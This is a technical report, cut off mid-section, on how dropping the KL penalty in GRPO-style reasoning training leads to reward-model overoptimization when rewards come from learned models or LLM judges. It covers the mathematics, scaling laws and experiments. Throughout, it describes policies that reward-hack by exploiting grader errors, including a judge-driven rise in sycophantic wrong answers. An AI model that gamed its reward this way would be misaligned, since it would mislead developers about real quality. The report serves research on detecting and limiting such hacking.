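# Reward-Model Overoptimization When Reasoning Training Without a KL Penalty Adds Learned Rewards

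## What is the KL penalty, and why did reasoning recipes drop it?

Reward-model overoptimization happens in reinforcement learning when a language model gets ever higher scores from an automatic grader while the quality of its answers stalls or falls. For years the usual safeguard was the KL penalty, a term in the training objective that lowers the model's reward as it moves away from its starting point. In 2025 many recipes for training reasoning models dropped the term. Developers using those recipes graded mathematics and code with rules that check correctness, which leave a model little to exploit. But developers also train models to chat, write and give advice, where no rule can separate good answers from bad ones and another neural network has to do the grading. The effect of training without the penalty is much less settled for these tasks than for mathematics.

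A language model goes through reinforcement learning after pretraining on a large body of text and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. In each round, the model writes several responses to a prompt, drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A grader gives each response a number, called the reward. An optimizer then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, and the next round starts with the adjusted model. Because each response is a random draw, researchers describe the model as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and they call it the policy.

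### Where the reward comes from

A verifiable reward comes from a rule. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an open recipe for training a reasoning model, uses a very simple one. A program extracts the text between two answer tags and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it does not. For programming problems, a set of test cases checks the answer instead.

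A learned reward comes from a neural network. The older form is the reward model, which turns human comparisons into a numerical score. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, asked which was better, and collected about 64,000 such comparisons. They then trained a network to minimize

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{better}}) - r(x, y_{\text{worse}})\big),$$

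where $x$ is the post, $r(x,y)$ is the score of summary $y$, and the logistic function σ turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance. The comparisons say nothing about absolute quality, and they cover only the sort of summary that people happened to compare. Outside that range the network still produces a score, but no data stand behind it.

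An LLM judge is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to grade responses. A reasoning judge writes out its thinking before it grades. Judges often use a rubric, which is a list of written criteria, and the rubric reward is the weighted share of those criteria that the judge marks as met. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the judge marks only the first and third as met, the reward is 0.7. A rubric reward is a learned reward, even though the criteria are written down, because a neural network decides whether each one is met. The training judge is the judge whose scores serve as the reward in training, as opposed to judges that only evaluate the result.

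Learned rewards are used mainly in the general-purpose stage of post-training, which targets chat, writing, helpfulness and other tasks without a checkable answer. Reasoning models need that stage too. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on rule-based rewards alone, and the model mixed languages in its answers. According to the survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), DeepSeek added supervised and preference-based training to the final stages of the successor, R1, to fix the model's language.

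The reward that training optimizes is called the proxy reward because, whatever the grader, it only stands in for what the developer wants. In experiments, researchers keep a stronger measure of quality out of training, such as human ratings or the scores of a much larger reward model, and call it the gold reward. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. Reward hacking is behavior that earns reward by exploiting errors in the proxy reward rather than by doing the task better.

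### KL divergence, one token at a time

To charge a policy for drifting, a recipe needs a measure of drift and a fixed point to measure from. The fixed point is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model, usually the starting checkpoint. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

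Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. Suppose that at some point in a response only two next tokens are possible. The reference gives them probability 0.5 each, and after some training the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence at that point is

$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 \approx 0.37 \text{ nats},$$

the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero.

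The order of the two models matters. With the reference first, the same numbers give 0.51 nats. Penalties put the policy first, and Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this makes the penalty large when the policy puts a lot of probability on text that was improbable under the reference. The penalty is comparatively small when the policy no longer produces text that the reference might have produced.

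Divergence also adds up over a response. A drift of 0.02 nats per token would be hard to notice at any single position, but over 500 tokens it comes to 10 nats. Some papers report KL per token and others report the total for a whole response, so their numbers are often not directly comparable.

### The GRPO objective

Most reasoning recipes build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It scores several responses to one prompt and reinforces those above the group's average. The policy is trying to maximize

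$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i,\,t}\frac{1}{G\,|o_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\Big]$$

Each prompt has $G$ responses, $o_1$ to $o_G$, and $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$. The weighted sum averages over responses and over the tokens in each. The rest has three parts.

- The advantage $\hat A_i$ is the reward of response $i$ minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one response in four is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, the correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A positive advantage pushes up the probability of every token in the response. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal.
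- The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the old policy, meaning the version that wrote this batch of responses. The clip cuts this ratio off at 1−ε and 1+ε, typically 0.8 and 1.2, and the result is $\bar\rho_{i,t}$. Once a token has moved past the boundary in the direction its advantage favors, moving it further brings no gain.
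- The last term is the KL penalty. It charges the policy β for each nat of divergence from the reference model.

In practice, the divergence is usually estimated rather than summed over the whole vocabulary. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it from the sampled token alone, as $u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. In the two-token example, the estimate is 0.14 when the policy samples the likely token and 2.39 when it samples the unlikely one. Weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, these average to 0.37, the exact divergence.

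GRPO is based on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm with the same clip. PPO recipes for language models usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO keeps it as a separate term. PPO also trains an additional network to predict rewards, while GRPO uses the group average instead. The penalty serves the same purpose in both algorithms. A KL-free recipe sets β = 0 and therefore doesn't need a reference model.

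### What the penalty was for

Stiennon and colleagues trained their summarizer with PPO on the reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and gave two reasons for the subtraction. It keeps the policy exploring, so that it does not collapse onto a single way of answering. And it keeps the policy's outputs close to the ones that the reward model saw in its own training, which is where its scores mean something.

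Stiennon and colleagues also tested what happens as the constraint loosens. Using an earlier version of their reward model, they trained policies with different values of β and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. For example, one Reddit post came from a 28-year-old who wondered whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. At 9 nats from the starting model, the summary is an ordinary sentence to that effect. At 260 nats, it begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries in this task had fewer than 48 tokens, so 260 nats is more than 5 nats per token, which is a very large drift.

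The mathematics of the penalty shows how β sets the balance. Lambert derives the policy that would maximize reward minus penalty if training ran to perfection:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The ideal policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. At β = 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. So even with a penalty, a large enough error in the reward can make a response likely when the reference model would almost never produce it. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring response, however unlikely it was under the reference model.

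GRPO originally included a KL penalty. The *DeepSeekMath* run used a learned reward model, even though its subject was mathematics, with a KL coefficient of β = 0.04 and 64 responses per question. The paper describes the KL penalty as the standard way to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model. It also warns that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the policy as training changes it, and tries an iterative version of GRPO that retrains the reward model on the policy's new outputs.

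### The case for removing it

The best-known argument for dropping the KL term comes from *DAPO* (March 2025), an open recipe from researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. They used it to train a 32-billion-parameter base model to score 50 points on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam. In one short paragraph, they write that training on human preferences aims to adjust the model's behavior without taking it far from where it began. They argue that a model learning to reason at length can diverge a great deal from its starting point, "thus this restriction is not necessary", and they leave the KL term out.

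This argument is sensible as far as it goes. A base model does not write thousands of tokens of self-checking mathematics, so a penalty for moving away from it would work against the purpose of the training. But the argument shows only that the policy has to move away from the base model, not that the grader still gives sound scores once it has. In its next section, *DAPO* rejects reward models because they tend to suffer from reward hacking. It instead uses a rule that gives +1 if the final answer is equivalent to the known one and −1 otherwise, so a correct integer gets +1 however strange the reasoning before it.

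*DAPO* removed the KL penalty and chose its reward together, and the removal relies on that choice of reward. The paper does not test the removal separately. Its table of improvements shows the score rising from 30 points to 50 in five steps, none of which is the removal of the KL term.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states directly that the need for a KL term depends on the kind of reward, which *DAPO* only implies. It argues that the term is useful with a reward model because it keeps the policy from straying too far from the region where that model is accurate. Rule-based verifiers remove that concern, so the paper's recipe, Dr. GRPO, sets β to zero and saves the memory and computation a reference model would use. Open-Reasoner-Zero also dropped the term, after Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the KL term in the loss, with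 it in the reward, and with neither. The version with neither had the best average across three benchmarks. The benchmarks and training data all had checkable answers, so the result supports dropping the KL term under a verifiable reward but doesn't test other kinds of reward.

Lambert, looking back over the reasoning models of 2025, explains the wider trend in much the same way: training runs grew longer, the reward became less prone to overoptimization, and many developers removed the penalty to let the policy explore. It is still common to omit the KL term and take the reward from a rule-based verifier, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does for mathematical reasoning with tools.

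Those verifiers were reliable in large part because the problems were chosen or rewritten to be easy to grade. Hu and colleagues excluded multiple-choice and proof problems because their rule could not grade them well. The *DAPO* team had a language model rewrite questions so that every answer was an integer, which a program can parse without mistakes. Someone training a model to write condolence letters can't filter the task this way. If they keep β = 0 and add a reward model or a judge, the recipe looks almost unchanged, but the reason Liu and colleagues gave for setting β to zero no longer applies. The evidence is divided on whether restoring the penalty would fix the problem.

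### Why clipping is not a substitute

KL-free recipes still contain the clip, which also limits how far the policy moves. It limits movement from a different place, however. The clip compares the current policy with the old policy, and in *DAPO*'s algorithm the old policy takes on the current weights at every training step. The reference model in a standard penalized run never moves. (In the iterative version of *DeepSeekMath* it does, but only once per iteration, each of which contains many steps.)

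Clipping limits each step but not the total drift from the reference model. *DAPO* gives the example of a token with probability 0.01. With ε = 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise it above 0.012 in one step, but the next step starts from 0.012, so the boundary moves to 0.0144. If the token grows to the boundary at every step, its probability reaches about 0.95 after 25 steps. If the reference model still gives the token 0.01, and all other tokens are counted as one alternative, the divergence at that position is then about 4.2 nats. *DAPO* also raises the upper boundary to 1.28 to help rare tokens gain probability, and at that rate the token passes 0.85 in 18 steps. For comparison, the largest Open-Reasoner-Zero model trained for 1,100 steps before its final phase.

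For small changes, *EPIC* (2026) relates a clip range ε to a divergence δ by ε = √(2δ), so the usual clip range of 0.2 corresponds to about 0.02 nats per token. This limit applies to each step separately.

Even within a step, clipping is only a soft limit. It removes the gradient for a token whose ratio has already crossed the boundary, but it does not pull the ratio back, and *EPIC* notes that it places no hard constraint on the probabilities. It also acts only on sampled tokens. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the probabilities of all the other tokens can drift past the boundary. In some recipes, clipping has no effect at all. Hu and colleagues make exactly one policy update per batch of responses, so the current and old policies are identical at the time of the update and every ratio equals 1. The learning rate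 is then the main limit on step size.

A run without a KL penalty may still stay close to its starting model. Lambert reviews experiments in which reinforcement learning, because it learns from the policy's own samples, settled on solutions closer to the starting model than supervised fine-tuning did, even without a penalty. But this tendency does not strengthen as the policy moves away, whereas a KL penalty grows by β with each additional nat of divergence.

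## Why does optimizing an imperfect reward eventually backfire?

A learned reward can score almost all of the reference model's responses correctly and still ruin the policy trained on it. A single badly overrated response can be enough to cause this, no matter how rarely the reference model writes it.

### A reversal with three responses

The formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty makes it possible to compute the effect by hand. With its normalizing constant $Z$ written out, it is

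$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big).$$

For any policy π, writing out the logarithms gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero if π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum.

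Now suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The good one has probability 0.3 under the reference model, the mediocre one 0.699, and an exploit 0.001. The gold rewards are 1, 0 and −1. The proxy scores the first two correctly but gives the exploit a 3. The optimal policy then changes with β as follows:

| β | Good | Mediocre | Exploit | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward | KL (nats) |
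|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.300 | 0.699 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.531 | 0.456 | 0.013 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.652 | 0.287 | 0.061 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.270 | 0.022 | 0.707 | 2.39 | −0.44 | 4.54 |
| → 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 6.91 |

At β = 1, the optimum multiplies the weight of the good response by $e$, about 2.7, and that of the exploit by $e^3$, about 20. The exploit's initial weight is so small that it still hardly matters, and the policy improves. At β = 0.3, the factors are 28 and 22,026, and the exploit dominates. The proxy reward keeps rising down the table, while the gold reward peaks near β = 0.6 and then falls below its starting value.

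An exploit's rarity gives little protection against it. The exploit overtakes the good response when $e^{2/\beta}$ exceeds 300, the ratio of their reference probabilities, which happens when β falls below 2/ln 300, or about 0.35. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer, at one response in a million, that threshold would fall only to about 0.16. Protection grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, while the size of the scoring error enters the exponent directly.

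The reversal disappears if the proxy gives the exploit a 0, as a sound verifier would. Mean gold reward is then 0.54 at β = 1 and 0.92 at β = 0.3, and it approaches 1 as β goes to zero. With this reward, the penalty only lowers gold reward. The argument for dropping the penalty in mathematics therefore holds, provided the grader doesn't overrate any response the policy can find. A rule-based grader with a loophole would produce the same table as a faulty reward model.

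### Why the error is hard to see beforehand

The proxy in this example looks excellent on samples from the reference model. It is wrong about one response in a thousand, and its mean squared error is 0.016. A developer who checked it on 500 of these samples would have a 61% chance of never seeing the exploit.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) works out a case of this kind with a real language model. The model answered trivia questions after a user said they believed a wrong answer. The researchers restricted it to two responses, the correct answer and the user's, so that they could compute the optimal policy from the formula without any training. The proxy reward came from an LLM judge prompted to reward agreement with the user. The original model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, while the optimal policy at a penalty weight equivalent to β =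 0.25 gave it 37.7% of the time.

They also tried correcting the judge with true labels on answers drawn from the original model. After 256 labels the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of the labels went to correct answers, where the judge's scores were not the problem. A judge prompted to reward agreement is an extreme case, but ordinary validation has the same weakness, since it measures the proxy on responses that the policy will soon stop producing.

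### Noise alone does not cause a reversal

Every learned reward contains some random error. This error makes the proxy overestimate the gold reward, but it can't by itself make the gold reward fall.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this for a simple case. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both are normally distributed, and both have mean zero. Among responses with proxy score $s$, the average gold reward is

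$$s \cdot \frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(noise)}}.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in proxy reward reflects a real improvement, so more optimization keeps making the responses better, without limit.

A decline requires errors that depend on the characteristics of the response. In the three-response example, the whole error falls on the worst response. Gao and colleagues describe a more realistic case, in which longer answers were usually better in the comparisons used to train the reward model. The model learns to reward length, and this works until the policy writes answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) separates two explanations that this example combines. The policy may reach responses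 unlike those in the training data, or the reward model may have learned a spurious preference from the start. A KL penalty targets the first problem but does less about the second, because the policy can exploit a spurious preference even when it stays close to the reference model.

### The fitted laws

Measuring the decline with human ratings is expensive because every point on the curve needs many comparisons. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, trained earlier on human preferences, as the gold reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized policies against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. They scaled the gold scores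 so that the initial policy starts at zero and the standard deviation is one.

They optimized in two ways, using reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n involves no training. It generates $n$ responses from the policy, keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence from the original policy is known to be $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so 1,000 samples correspond to about 6 nats and 60,000 to about 10.

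One question shows what the proxy was picking. Asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the policy produced "A sponge" as the best of 10 responses, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Single questions are erratic (at 30,000 samples the gold score recovered to 0.55, with an answer about potholes), but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues fitted

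$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $R$ is the gold reward and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, $a$ describes how fast gold reward rises at first and $b$ how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down later.

Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, $a - 2bd = 0$, so the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$. For reinforcement learning, $a - b\log d - b = 0$, so the peak is at

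$$d = \exp(a/b - 1),$$

and the gold reward there is $b$ times $d$. The gain is back to zero at $d = \exp(a/b)$, which is $e$, or about 2.7, times as far out.

For example, if $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$ in reinforcement learning (values chosen for easy arithmetic), the gold reward peaks at 1.48 standard deviations above the start, when $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$, or about 55 nats. At $d = e^3 \approx 20$, or about 403 nats, the entire gain is gone. If a better reward model lowers $b$ to 0.15, the peak is twice as high and moves to 403 nats, where the gain with the weaker model had fallen to zero. Because $b$ is in the exponent of the peak's distance, a modest improvement in the reward model allows much more optimization before the gold reward starts to fall.

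The coefficients changed in this direction. With reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fitted reward models of every size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. With best-of-n, both coefficients varied smoothly with size. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy neither reduced nor worsened overoptimization. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, although the larger one gained less from optimization.

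The law also suggests that retraining the reward model should help. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each and the same coefficients throughout, the final gold reward is $b\,d \log k$ higher than with a single reward model. In the numerical case with $b = 0.2$, retraining once halfway to $d = 20$ would turn a gain of zero into a gain of about 2.8. Gao and colleagues derive this from simplifying assumptions and did not run the experiment.

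The rise and fall is well supported, but its exact formula is less certain. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n law from data up to 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results at 10 nats. The law for reinforcement learning has weaker support. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it must be wrong near the start, and the researchers chose it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. Rafailov and colleagues found that it also fits methods such as direct preference optimization, which train on comparisons without a separate reward model, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

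Almost all of the reinforcement-learning runs used to fit the law had no KL penalty, so it describes the type of run this report covers, although those runs used 2022 models and PPO. In a separate test, adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

The KL divergence at which gold reward peaks for one optimization method can't be used as a limit for another. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. Some of that divergence comes from changes in wording that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence.

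### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one in September 2026 from a deliberately simple model. The world contains many possible responses, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. The developer has $M$ pairwise comparisons, and the policy may move at most $K$ nats from a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Then the average gain in gold reward over the base policy is at most

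$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The proof has two halves, one for each quantity inside the minimum.

The first half limits what a policy can gain from $K$ nats of drift, even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. A standard inequality bounds the average of any quantity $f$ under the new policy by the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old one. Take $f$ to be $t$ times the chosen response's reward above the mean. Under the base policy that reward is normally distributed, so the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

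$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

for every positive $t$. The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This is where the square root of the divergence comes from.

The second half limits what a policy can gain from $M$ comparisons, even with unlimited drift. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of them are candidates for the prompt at hand. The data contain no information about the remaining candidates, so choosing one of them brings no gain on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ responses. The largest of $N$ normal draws lies about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean, which gives the bound $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. This bound holds for any way of turning the comparisons into a reward model.

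Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a policy that come within a constant factor of the bound, so the bound can be improved by at most that factor. They conclude that the KL budget should grow with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger one lets the policy optimize against errors.

The useful budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data adds only 2.3 nats. If $p$ is 0.01, the budget is 7.6 nats with 100,000 comparisons, and the gain is at most 3.9σ. With a million comparisons, the budget is 9.9 nats and the gain is at most 4.45σ.

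A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies on increasingly large subsets, starting with 600 comparisons. They then recorded the highest gold reward each proxy could reach on 128 new prompts. A curve of the form $c_0 + c_1\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97 to 99% of the variation when the labels were noise-free, and about 95 to 96% when noise had flipped a third of them. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, linear growth in $M$ explained only 57%.

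That is strong evidence for very slow growth in $M$, but weaker evidence for the theorem's exact form. With the smallest proxy, a plain $\log M$ fitted about as well as its square root. Because the fit has two free constants, it tests the shape of the growth but not its size. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a direct calculation of the tilted optimum, with no reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning uses KL much less efficiently, so a KL limit of 8 or 10 nats would be a poor stopping rule for a real training run. The bound is also only an upper limit, so it explains why gold reward stops rising but not why it then falls. The fall comes from errors like those in the three-response example.

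### When even the penalty can fail

So far, a large enough β has always contained the exploit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that for some reward errors no β is large enough. This depends on the tail of the proxy reward's distribution under the reference model, meaning how fast extreme scores become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a score $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $x$. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and power laws are heavy-tailed.

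Their main theorem states that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as small as you like. The construction is simple. Pick a very high score $t$ and raise the probability of exceeding it to $c/t$, leaving the rest of the distribution in proportion. The average reward goes up by at least about $c$. The divergence is roughly

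$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(\text{score} > t)}.$$

Suppose the probability of exceeding $t$ is $t^{-3}$, and $c$ is 10. For $t = 1{,}000$, the policy has to produce a response that exceeds $t$ one time in a hundred, which takes a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. For $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it has to do so only one time in a hundred thousand, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. Rarer and more extreme exploits therefore require less divergence. With a normal distribution, the divergence grows with $t$ instead, because the logarithm grows like $t^2$ and outweighs the factor $1/t$.

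A policy like this almost always responds as the reference model would, so its average gold reward barely improves, while its average proxy reward is enormous. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The formula for π\* also shows the failure. With a heavy-tailed reward, the sum $Z$ is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no optimum.

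In theory, if the error and the gold reward are instead both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the gold reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's gold reward grows without bound as β goes to zero.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrates. A policy that used the best one they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points despite drifting by more than 13 nats. They therefore attribute the decline that Gao and colleagues measured to errors that depend on quality rather than to heavy tails. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out worse exploits.

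In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the proxy reward's tails heavy. They raised the size of each proxy score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged but makes extreme scores far more extreme. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a KL weight of 1. Despite the KL penalty, the gold reward, which came from a stronger reward model, rose and then collapsed. When they replaced KL with Rényi divergences of order 2 to 10, which penalize a large increase in the probability of a few responses more heavily, the gold reward mostly rose and leveled off. This confirms that the mechanism can operate in real training, though only with an artificial reward.

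GRPO partly limits the effect of heavy-tailed rewards. Because it divides by the group's standard deviation, a single outlier among eight responses can't have an advantage above √7 (about 2.6), however high its score. But the outlier then takes up nearly all of the group's signal, and the other seven responses get almost the same negative advantage regardless of their quality.

A judge's score between 0 and 10 or a rubric reward between 0 and 1 can't be heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. The ordinary case can still occur, as it does in the three-response example, where rewards stay between 0 and 3.

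### What β = 0 leaves in place

According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when β = 0 the objective depends only on the expected reward and no longer on the base model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the result as an infinite update on the reward. The last row of the table shows this case for the three-response example.

Real runs stop before they reach that row. The number of steps, the learning rate and the path the optimizer takes limit the drift.

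The policy learns only from responses it has sampled, so training cannot reinforce an exploit until it appears in one of them. An exploit with a probability of 0.001 per response appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. But if the same exploit works on every prompt, a batch of 128 prompts with eight responses each contains about one such response on average. Over hundreds of steps, the policy will almost certainly find it.

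Reinforcement learning's tendency to stay near its starting model also has a theoretical basis. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that, under suitable conditions, policy-gradient training without any penalty converges to the optimal policy closest in KL to the starting model. How much this limits drift depends on the reward. A verifier gives every correct answer the same score, so many policies are optimal, and the closest one is the starting model restricted to its correct answers. If the starting model is right 30% of the time, that policy is only 1.2 nats away. A reward model gives almost every response a different score, so there is practically only one optimal policy, which always produces the top-scoring response. Training then has no closer optimum to converge to, however far that policy is from the starting model.

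The number of steps and the learning rate still limit how far the policy moves, but developers often set them for other reasons. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, even though PPO limits each step. The distance $d$ in their law therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and a higher learning rate reaches the same distance in fewer steps. Gold reward returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, so a run that peaks at step 400 would lose all its gains by about step 1,090, while the proxy reward was still rising.

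## What happens when a KL-free run is graded by a learned reward?

In the most direct experiments so far, the policy learned to satisfy the grader at the expense of the task. Gao and colleagues' fitted laws predict this, but they are based on 2022 models trained mostly with PPO. Several 2026 experiments used the newer recipe, GRPO with β = 0, and a language model as the grader.

### Small judges trained to imitate a large one

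Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated Gao and colleagues' design in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored responses to a wide mix of user instructions in whole numbers from 0 to 9. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 of these scores. These judges learned to output a score directly, without reasoning first.

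The small judges were trained on the gold judge's labels, so any difference between their scores and the gold judge's is an error relative to their training target. The experiment can measure this error without determining whether gpt-oss-120b's preferences match people's.

The policies started from three post-trained models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They trained for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 instructions that the judges had not seen, with eight responses per instruction. Liu and colleagues left out the KL penalty because they had not found that it improved performance. The training judge and the gold judge periodically scored each policy's responses to held-out instructions.

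The reward was the training judge's expected score. If the judge gave a probability of 0.7 to a score of 8 and 0.3 to a score of 9, the reward was 8.3. This gives GRPO a finer signal than whole-number scores, which often tie.

With enough training, most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge. Their gold scores rose, then fell. Liu and colleagues found severe reward hacking by the end of training with every size of judge and every starting model. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. With the smallest judge, the gold score fell very low while the training judge's score kept rising.

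The effect of judge size agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger proxy reward model lowered the coefficient $b$, so gold score peaked at a higher value and a larger KL divergence. The match is only qualitative because the newer curves plot gold score against training steps, not KL divergence.

The score's upper limit of 9 rules out catastrophic overoptimization, but it doesn't weaken the training signal near the top of the scale. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a group with four responses at 8.98 and four at 8.99 produces advantages of −1 and +1, the same as a group split evenly between 2 and 8. Training therefore keeps optimizing for hundredths of a point at full strength, whether or not those gains also raise the gold judge's score.

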